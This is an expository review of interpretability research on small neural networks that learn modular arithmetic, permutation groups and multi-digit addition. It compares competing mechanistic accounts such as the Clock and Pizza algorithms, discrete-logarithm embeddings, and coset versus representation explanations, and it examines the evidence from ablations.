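In an ideal Pizza, the difference alone determines the correct logit, so $q$ is 0. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with full attention scored 0.85. For an ideal Clock, $q$ is undefined because the correct logit is the same for every pair, which makes both standard deviations zero. A real Clock's score therefore reflects the remaining irregularities but does not measure their size.

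Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as grounds for ruling out a Clock. Their cutoff for distance irrelevance is somewhat arbitrary. They describe values up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza, but use 0.6 as the boundary when they map where each algorithm occurs.

### Phase changes and other solutions

At a fixed width of 128, networks changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks needed a higher rate to switch, and the boundary between Pizza and Clock networks was nearly a straight line. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the MLP becoming more capable relative to attention as width increases, since each attention weight remains a single number. The pattern also held when they used a smoother activation function than ReLU, gave the two positions separate embeddings or added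 an equals sign to the input, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues.

Full attention makes the Clock likely but does not guarantee it. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with full attention that had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of another network with full attention, but it gradually faded. Some networks may use one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest.

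These maps leave out most of the trained networks. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings. For two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent. In the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these solutions for later study.

The criterion behind that result was strict, so it may be weaker evidence against a single clean algorithm than it seems. A network counted as circular only if the four main directions of its embedding table matched pure waves with an average score of at least 0.995. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings like Lissajous curves, the figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so they may still represent numbers by sines and cosines. In their own one-layer networks, McCracken and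 colleagues found that a sine wave in each number described the input to the vast majority of neurons. This suggests that irregular-looking embeddings can feed regular neurons, although it does not show what each excluded network computes.

How the two numbers enter the MLP also mattered a lot. When Zhong and colleagues concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them, a network with a single hidden layer usually had very high distance irrelevance and was less likely to have circular embeddings. Its logits resembled those of a Clock, but it had no attention to perform the Clock's multiplication. So logits that don't depend on $a-b$ are not proof that a network uses the Clock's original mechanism.

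### How the neurons double an angle

The simplest formula for doubling an angle uses four absolute values, but trained networks use more neurons than it needs. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 neurons for a single circle and confirmed numerically that the neurons together produced the doubled angle. Yip and colleagues explained why such a group works. They trained transformers with constant attention on arithmetic modulo 59 and analysed in detail one whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22.

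Nearly every neuron in it works at one frequency. Neuron $i$ receives a wave with some phase $\phi_i$ (a shift along the circle) and affects the logits through another wave with phase $\psi_i$. Yip and colleagues noticed that $\psi_i$ is almost exactly twice $\phi_i$. If we leave out the factor in $a-b$ and write $r_i$ for the strength of each neuron, the group contributes

$$\sum_i r_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$$

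to the logit of $c$. With many neurons whose phases cover the whole circle, this sum approximates the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron is one rectangle under the curve. Its strength sets the width, and its activation multiplied by the output wave sets the height. The identity holds because ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the remaining humps contain a smaller wave at double the frequency. The output weights also run at double the phase, so they pick out this wave, while the other waves cancel over a full turn.

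Over all inputs, the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues also wanted to bound this error without running the network on every pair of inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the width and position of each rectangle limit how far it can deviate from the curve. They added up these limits, plus the small error from assuming $\psi_i = 2\phi_i$, in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The resulting upper bounds on the error are between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency.

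A bound below 100 per cent is informative, since a formula that always gave zero would be off by 100 per cent. But these bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, because errors cancel between neighbouring rectangles and the proof cannot use this cancellation. At frequency 12, the spacing between neighbouring phases averages 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. This is about as uneven as random placement would be, although Yip and colleagues describe it as roughly uniform. How the network keeps its error so small with such irregular rectangles remains unexplained.

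The pattern was common in further runs but not universal. Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all neurons, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. In 78 of those 100 networks, the phase doubling held closely at every key frequency. The actual errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of the 358 frequencies in the 100 networks.

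These networks had constant attention and so should have been Pizzas, but the Clock's formula fitted the main example better, explaining 98 per cent of the variance in the logits against 86 per cent for the Pizza's. Yip and colleagues resolved this discrepancy by splitting ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, $x/2 + |x|/2$. On the absolute-value half alone, the Pizza's formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock's 85 per cent. The linear half passes on a weaker wave at double each neuron's main frequency, which contributes exactly the correction that the accompanying circles provide. This correction fills in the blind spot and removes much of the dependence on $a-b$.

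This also explains an apparent conflict with Zhong and colleagues, who found that the Pizza's formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock's only 75 per cent. They had first reduced the embeddings to a single circle, which removes the doubled frequency. They also trained their networks with far stronger weight decay, 2 instead of 0.01, which may have pruned the accompanying circles further.

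Variance explained is a weak test for telling the Clock from the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares learning rules on networks that add modulo 31, reports that the Clock's formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial logits built from the Pizza's formula, and vice versa. The figures of 84 to 92 per cent that Nanda and colleagues obtained for their two-layer networks therefore do not by themselves rule out a Pizza.

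### One template for several circuits

McCracken and colleagues looked for what such networks have in common. They trained transformers with fixed and with learned attention, and plain MLPs, with one to four layers each. In the first layer, they found, the input to nearly every neuron before ReLU has the form

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa+\phi^L)+\cos(wb+\phi^R).$$

They call a neuron simple if it is the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$ at the same frequency, with no product terms. Its effect on the logits is a wave in $c$ whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. When the input phases are equal, the output phase is double that phase, which is the pattern Yip and colleagues describe. Replacing the neurons in MLPs with fitted waves of this type left accuracy at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings. In multi-layer transformers, the later layers also needed waves in $a+b$.

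This is consistent with what Nanda and colleagues found, that the neurons they studied follow polynomials with products of waves, because they fitted the neurons' output after ReLU, which itself creates such products.

McCracken and colleagues interpret the whole computation as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 15 = 3 × 5. If a number from 0 to 14 has remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder restricts the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

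A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no such factors. A neuron can still restrict the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. At frequency 14 modulo 113, the numbers nearest to 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. 17 has different neighbours at other frequencies, so it is the only answer that ranks highest at every frequency.

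Their proof that the number of frequencies need only grow logarithmically rests on an explicit bound. Suppose $m$ frequencies, chosen at random, contribute equal cosines to the logits for a modulus $n$. The correct answer then leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with 90 per cent probability at $n = 59$, and 13 are enough at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The theorem gives a number of frequencies that is sufficient for a good margin, but a trained network may use a different number. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding table use all of the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and they do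 not know why.

With the composite modulus 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, which is some evidence that the comparison with the theorem is more than a metaphor. However, nearly any network that combines a few frequencies of sinusoidal neurons fits the template, and McCracken and colleagues write that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the same features. Fitting the template therefore doesn't show whether the two compute those features in the same way.

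### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the previous one, make the stronger claim that networks with fixed and with learned attention implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. They consider all first-layer neurons of one frequency together, and ask what shape the 3,481 input pairs form in the space of these neurons' values before ReLU. For simple neurons the answer depends only on the phases. Writing $\theta_a = wa$ and $\theta_b = wb$, and expanding the cosines for a neuron with equal phases $\phi^L = \phi^R = \phi$, gives

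$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

Such neurons depend on the input only through the two coordinates of $E_a+E_b$, which is twice the midpoint used by the Pizza, so the pairs fill a flat disc. If the two phases differ from neuron to neuron, the neurons depend separately on $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where $a$ sets the position in one direction around it and $b$ sets the position in the other. Adding the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ maps the torus onto the disc.

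The theorem allows only these two shapes. A Clock that combines the angles before the MLP would instead form a circle there, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that real networks do not learn such a Clock.

To support this, they first examined the neurons of one frequency in a Pizza model and a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, so both had the disc. A network that received the two embeddings side by side needed four directions of about equal size, as expected for the torus. In both the Clock and Pizza models, the summed activity of the neurons was strongest where $a$ and $b$ were close, although this dependence was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

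They then trained 703 networks of each of four types: transformers with fixed and with learned attention, an MLP that adds the embeddings, and an MLP that concatenates them. For every neuron, they recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most. In all types except the last, these pairs clustered around $a=b$, which indicates equal phases.

Finally, they computed Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities of a shape. A disc has one piece and no loops or cavities, a circle has one piece and one loop, and a torus has one piece, two loops and one cavity. Across 100 seeds for each architecture and depth, the first layer was usually a disc in both kinds of transformer and a torus in the side-by-side MLP. Later layers approached a circle because the logits have to arrange the inputs by their sum.

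### What remains of the difference

The theorem's first assumption already excludes the Clock. A simple neuron contains no products of waves, and a network that added the angles before the MLP would need them. The theorem is therefore not independent evidence against the Clock, and whether its exclusion applies to real networks depends on how well simple neurons describe them. Most neurons fit that description, but some do not. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with learned attention also receive a wave in the combined angle, and they describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity.

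That agrees well with the mainline model of Nanda and colleagues, where attention formed products at only two of the five key frequencies. The geometric results refute a Clock in which attention does all the multiplying, but they do not contradict the findings that the MLP's output contains waves in $a+b$ and that the logits closely follow the Clock's formula.

The theorem also covers only the first layer, one frequency at a time, and any mismatch between the phases, however slight, puts a network in its torus case. Transformers with learned attention show some spread around $a=b$, so strictly speaking their shape is a nearly flat torus, and whether to call it a disc is a matter of degree.

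The paper's appendix reports the size of the differences as a maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. It gives this distance for the location of the neurons' peaks and for the two measures of Zhong and colleagues.

| Networks compared | Neuron peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
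| Fixed attention and MLP that adds | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Both kinds of MLP | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

On every measure, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than any other pair in the table. But all the differences are statistically significant, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the difference in gradient symmetricity very strong, although they summarise the two as very close under all metrics. Individual networks overlap, so neither measure is always enough to identify the type of attention. In the appendix, they also infer from the distance between the transformers and the MLP that adds that the transformers are not performing vector addition. This is awkward for their main argument, which is that the transformers share that MLP's disc.

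The new networks were also trained under different conditions from the original ones, with a much smaller weight penalty and 90 per cent of the table used for training, so they do not replicate the earlier experiment. The re-analysis of released models covers only one model of each type.

The result from the reduced embeddings is the hardest to fit into the single-algorithm account. If all neurons of a frequency responded only to the midpoint, their combined effect would shrink towards zero at the blind spot. But the full-attention network of Zhong and colleagues lost no accuracy there when it had only one circle left. One possible explanation is the small part of the neurons' input that the disc leaves out. It accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the released Clock model, but the midpoint is almost zero near the blind spot, so even a weak product from attention could decide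 the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this by removing that part.

The evidence favours a continuum over two separate algorithms. In both kinds of transformer, the MLP works mainly from the sum of the two embeddings and does most of the multiplying. Learned attention also adds products, and how much it adds varies with the width of the network and even between frequencies. Doubled frequencies can hide the Pizza's characteristic factor if one examines only the logits. The side-by-side MLP differs more clearly because it keeps the two numbers separate until ReLU, but it ends with nearly the same logits.

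Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes the case as fully resolved, but researchers have not adopted a single description. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still applies the original measures, and finds a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in all its networks. These networks have separate input weights for the two numbers, so they should also show little trace of the Pizza under the geometric account.

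## Modular multiplication and the choice of mathematical basis

In networks that learn modular addition, the Fourier transform of the weights has a few sharp peaks. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues applied the same transform to networks that multiply and found no such peaks (*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, 2024). They trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the multiplication table modulo 97. Every frequency appeared at about the same strength, mostly as cosines, in both the embeddings and the map from neurons to logits. They did not try to write the computation as an algorithm.

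In one experiment, they froze everything in a trained network except its embedding and output tables, then retrained those two tables on another operation. Frozen parts from an addition network sped up learning multiplication, and vice versa. Frozen embeddings, by contrast, hindered learning. The two operations therefore seemed to share the middle of the computation but not the representation of numbers. This test is only a rough guide, since frozen parts from a subtraction network did not help even with subtraction.

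### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 cycle through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. These are all the numbers except zero, so 3 is called a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 3 is raised to produce it.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
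|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine of 60° × logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The logarithms of 2 and 4 are 2 and 4, which sum to 6. The powers repeat every six steps, so 6 counts as 0, and the number with logarithm 0 is 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

The last row of the table is a single wave in the logarithm. Its values fall smoothly from 1 to −1 and rise again in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, but jump up and down in the usual order. A classical result on Gauss sums shows that, for any prime modulus, the sine and cosine of such a wave, taken together, have the same strength at every non-zero frequency of the original numbers. A network that used only one frequency of the logarithm would therefore have a flat spectrum under the usual transform.

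### The Discrete-Log Clock

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, tested whether this explains the flat spectrum. Nguyen used the same network and training settings as Nanda and colleagues, but for multiplication modulo 113. Nguyen left out zero, which has no logarithm, and trained on 3,763 of the remaining 12,544 pairs. The network memorised them by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

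Nguyen then analysed the same weights once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them in order of their logarithms to base 3. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates.

| Measure | Usual order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
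| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for the logarithms of $a$, $b$ and a candidate answer $c$, Nguyen proposes that the logit of $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)}{112}\right).$$

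This is the Clock's formula for addition, applied to logarithms modulo 112. The network doesn't have to calculate logarithms, because its embedding table has a separate row for each number, which can store that number's position on each circle.

There is strong reason to expect this result because, once zero is excluded, the multiplication table modulo 113 is the addition table modulo 112 with the tokens renamed. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the network or its training distinguishes the two tasks. If small transformers learn addition modulo 112 with a few frequencies, they must learn multiplication modulo 113 in the same way.

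Nguyen also found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For the modulus 113, about 80 per cent of random seeds produced the mechanism. Nguyen calls this universal, but does not describe what the models trained from the other seeds learned.

The evidence consists of patterns in the weights and activations. Nguyen reports no ablation or activation patching, although such tests could check the formula's predictions. The logarithms of $c$ and $113-c$ always differ by 56, which is a whole number of turns at frequencies 2, 8 and 56. Only frequency 47 separates the two numbers. Removing that frequency should therefore leave every correct answer tied with its negative and cut accuracy to about half. The spectra also don't show whether the network combines the logarithms like a Clock or a Pizza, since both begin with the same circles.

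The logarithm explains why Furuta and colleagues saw every frequency, but it does not by itself explain why they saw mostly cosines. Their networks also had to handle zero, and a separate vector for zero could produce the bias toward cosines because it adds a cosine of equal size at every ordinary frequency and no sines. Even-numbered frequencies of the logarithm could also contribute, because their waves have the same value at $a$ and $-a$. Neither paper tests these explanations.

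### Numbers without an inverse

With a composite modulus, multiplication cannot always be undone. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so the product does not determine which number was multiplied by 3. No single logarithm covers the whole multiplication table. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in one-layer transformers, mainly with the modulus 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 and the full table, including zero.

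They divide the numbers into classes according to their greatest common divisor with 165. Each class is closed under multiplication and has its own identity, a number that leaves every member of the class unchanged when multiplied by it. For modulus 15, for example, the numbers that share only the factor 3 with the modulus are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their identity is 6, so 6 × 12 = 72 leaves remainder 12. Within this class, 12 even has an inverse, 3, because 12 × 3 = 36 leaves remainder 6.

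Chen and colleagues propose that the network first determines which class the product belongs to and then scores the candidates within that class. If $c^\sharp$ is the inverse of $c$ within its class, the score of $c$ is highest when $abc^\sharp$ equals the identity of the class. For 4 × 3 modulo 15, the candidate 12 meets this condition because its inverse is 3, and 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 leaves remainder 6, which is the identity of the class.

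The embeddings for modulus 165 were hard to interpret with the numbers in their usual order. After Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers by class and then by their logarithms within each class, a few frequencies accounted for most of the variation. They also built artificial logits from these frequencies and compared them with the real ones.

| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Key frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Logit variance explained |
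|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | not reported | not reported | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | not reported | not reported | 99.4% |

The eighth class contains only zero. The embedding results are most informative for the large classes, where about a tenth to a fifth of the frequencies explain nearly all of the embeddings. The logit results are weakest for these classes, with the lowest fit for the 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses, a case that needs no new theory. The 99.4 per cent in the last row means little, because that class has only two candidates to tell apart.

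The logit comparison also covers only candidates in the correct class, so it cannot show how the network rules out the others. The evidence for that step comes from the attention weights, which in one of the four heads change in blocks that follow the classes. The other three heads have finer patterns within the blocks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is "only correlational" and leave ablations and patching to later work.

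Chen and colleagues' results also allow a shorter description than eight separate classes. A number modulo 165 is determined by its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, each of which is either zero or has a logarithm. The eight classes are the possible combinations of zero and non-zero remainders. They found that different classes reuse the same frequencies for the factors they share, as one would expect if the network worked with the three remainders. Their theory does not extend to moduli with a repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, for example, 2 × 2 = 0, so 2 belongs to a class with no identity.

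### Matrices or cosets

Researchers had already disagreed about a related task, in which networks learn to combine permutations. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$, and applying one after another gives a permutation that is also in the group. The order matters, so the task is not equivalent to addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses the task, points out that the test pairs are new combinations of permutations already seen in training.

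In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained such networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these can be 2 × 2 rotation matrices, whose entries are the Clock's sines and cosines. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

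Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of the sign representation, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the directions for the standard representation of $ab$ from the neurons raised the loss from $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used this algorithm, though different seeds led to different representations.

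In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values, and that all permutations in the same coset shared a value. In the simplest case, a coset contains all permutations that send a given object to a given place.

A neuron can use these values to test whether $ab$, which means $b$ followed by $a$, sends object $j$ to place $i$. Suppose $b$ sends $j$ to place $m$, and $a$ sends whatever is in place $n$ to $i$. Then $ab$ sends $j$ to $i$ exactly when $m = n$. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron receives the value of $n$ minus the value of $m$. This difference is zero if the places match and positive or negative if they don't. ReLU passes on only positive values, so a second neuron with the signs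 reversed detects the negative differences. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and place, identify any permutation of five objects.

Much of the original evidence fits both accounts. The trace of a permutation in the standard representation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The score of $c$ is therefore the number of objects that $c$ and $ab$ send to the same place, minus one. Counting shared cosets gives the same score, so a good fit to the logits cannot show which account is correct. Nor can an ablation that removes the structure both accounts predict.

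The inputs to individual neurons were more informative. Across 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, over 99.2 per cent of neurons met Stander and colleagues' criterion for concentration on cosets, most of them almost perfectly. This doesn't follow from the representation account. Apart from the sign, Stander and colleagues also found no stored representation matrices or matrix multiplication.

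They then replaced ReLU with the absolute value. The coset account predicts that this should help, because each neuron would respond to every mismatch instead of half of them. The average loss fell from $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm.

McCracken and colleagues say that these results refute the claim that networks generally use the representation algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reached a more moderate conclusion in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the neurons have both properties, which together point to a more specific structure. In the standard representation, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit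 needs all 25 pairs. Another representation with matrices of the same size needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 pairs, which explains why networks learn it less often.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to try to prove how accurate a network is without running it on every input. They built an idealised network from each explanation and calculated how far the trained network could deviate from it before an answer might change. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0 per cent for every network. With their own explanation, it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, and the calculation took about a third as long as checking every input. They found specific ways in which many of the other networks departed from their explanation, so it remains incomplete.

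They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions could therefore have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. The failed proofs are not strong evidence against it, since a loose calculation can also produce a bound of zero.

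### What a failed search can show

Furuta and colleagues measured the flat spectrum correctly, but it does not show that the network lacks a compact algorithm. Whether a spectrum is flat depends on the basis, the set of elementary patterns into which the analysis splits the weights. Someone choosing another basis could find waves in noise by trying enough of the enormous number of ways to reorder 112 numbers. Nguyen's reordering avoids this problem because it comes from the multiplication table and uses no information about the trained weights.

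For other operations the right basis is less obvious. Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern for $a^2+ab+b^2$, which they describe as non-factorisable, and their networks did not generalise when trained on 30 per cent of its table. The expression has no factors with whole-number coefficients in ordinary algebra, but modulo 97 it equals $(a+36b)(a+62b)$. A network could therefore compute the two brackets by addition, then multiply them by adding their logarithms. This would require two different bases in sequence, and a single Fourier transform of the embeddings might not show either clearly. It is unknown whether any network learns this.

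The same limit applies to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in large language models. A single neuron in an addition network also favours a scattered set of answers, and the rotation is visible only when we look at all the neurons of one frequency together. Accurate labels for individual neurons therefore do not rule out a shorter description of the group. But this does not show that a better basis exists, and anyone who claims there is a hidden algorithm still has to find and test it.

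## Ablating small networks that add multi-digit numbers

When each digit is a separate token, researchers know the likely parts of the computation in advance: a sum for each column and the carries between columns. They therefore don't have to search for the right basis, but they still have to find where a network computes each part and how far it can pass a carry. Two early studies investigated this mainly through ablation. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a one-layer network that fails on long carries, and *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) analyses two-layer networks that add without errors.

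### Why carries are hard from the left

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) give an example to show why a network cannot add by interpolating between similar sums. In binary, 1 + 126 is 01111111 and 1 + 127 is 10000000, so changing one bit of the question changes all eight bits of the answer. Their small transformers wrote the lowest bit first, which made training much faster.

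Writing the answer from the right breaks a carry cascade into small steps. In decimal, if the digits in a column sum to 9, the answer digit just written there shows whether a carry arrived. If it is 0, a carry arrived and moves on to the next column. If it is 9, no carry arrived. A network that writes from the left has no earlier answer digit to use when it writes the first one.

### One stream per digit

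Quirke and Barez trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads on about 1.8 million five-digit questions, with extra cascades among them. They describe addition through simple sub-tasks. If $D_i$ and $D'_i$ are the digits in column $i$, counted from 0 at the units, the two basic ones are the digit sum and the simple carry:

$$S_i = (D_i+D'_i) \bmod 10, \qquad C_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D_i+D'_i \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

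A third sub-task checks whether the column sums to exactly 9. With $N_i = 1$ if it does and 0 if not, their pseudocode for an answer digit amounts to

$$A_i = (S_i + C_{i-1} + N_{i-1}C_{i-2}) \bmod 10.$$

The last term lets a carry cross only one column that sums to 9. Each answer digit depends on three columns, and the network computes it without using its results for the other digits. Quirke and Barez call these separate calculations "streams". They all run through the same heads and MLP, at different token positions.

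The attention patterns suggested this division. At the position where the network outputs $A_3$, one head attends to the two digits in column 3, another to those in column 2, and the third to those in column 1. At the next position, all three heads move one column to the right. Networks that add 10-digit and 15-digit numbers showed the same pattern.

Quirke and Barez chose three attention heads because the patterns were clearest. With two heads, the network still learned to add, but a single head covered several columns. A network with untidy attention patterns can still add correctly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One spread its attention over all the tokens. The other was trained with a penalty on attention links and used only a few of them.

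The training curves also differ by digit. The first answer digit, which is always 0 or 1, improved fastest, and the units digit, which needs no carry, settled quickly. In the middle columns, the loss fell on questions without carries before it fell on questions with a simple carry. The curve was much noisier for questions where a carry passes across a 9. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found similar curves for these question types in another one-layer network. They attribute the noise to heads that concentrate on only three adjacent digits.

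To check each head's role, Quirke and Barez replaced the head's output with its average. On questions without carries, removing either of the two carry heads raised the loss only from 0.05 to 0.08. Removing the head that they link to the digit sum raised it to 3.7, which is worse than the 2.3 from guessing among ten digits. This confirms the role of the digit-sum head but provides little evidence about the carry heads, because these questions do not need a carry.

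Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP works as a lookup table with 60 entries, one for each combination of the ten digit sums, the three states of the next column (carry, sum of 9 or neither) and the two states of the column after that. They say they have not proven this experimentally.

They also ablated each token position in turn. Ablating the positions before the equals sign had no effect, while ablating each of the six positions from the equals sign onward affected mainly one answer digit. They conclude that the network starts only at the equals sign, although it could have begun working out carries earlier, and then completes each digit in one step. But a one-layer network can only work this way, because its attention reads only the embeddings of earlier tokens and no intermediate result at one position can reach another. Any one-layer adder would give the same ablation result, so it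 isn't evidence for a particular algorithm.

### The carry that stops too soon

Quirke and colleagues later illustrated the network's limits with two sums. It correctly answers 045 + 046 with 0091, where the units sum to 11 and the carry raises the tens digit from 8 to 9. As mentioned earlier, it incorrectly answers 555 + 446 with 0901, where the carry has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds.

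The wrong answer differs slightly from what the original pseudocode predicts. The table compares the full pseudocode with a rule that uses only the digit sum and the simple carry.

| Column of 555 + 446 | Sum of the pair | Correct digit | Digit sum and simple carry | Full pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

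Both rules lose the carry, but the simpler one loses it a column earlier. The network's error rate fits the full pseudocode better. Two random digits produce a carry on their own 45 per cent of the time and sum to 9 in 10 per cent of cases. In random five-digit questions, the simpler rule would fail whenever a carry crosses at least one column that sums to 9, which happens in 17.4 per cent of cases, while the full pseudocode would fail only when it crosses two or more, which happens in 1.35 per cent. When Quirke and colleagues reproduced the one-layer network, it got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26 per cent. If those questions were random, the network must usually carry across a single 9, and 0901 is not its typical error.

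Few random questions contain a carry that crosses two 9s, so the network can get nearly all of those questions wrong and still score close to 99 per cent. Average loss can hide these errors too. Questions that pass a carry across a 9 made up only 6 per cent of the enriched training data, or about four in each batch of 64, and many of those carries cross only one 9. Quirke and Barez found high loss on the longer cascades, even though their final training loss was below 0.001.

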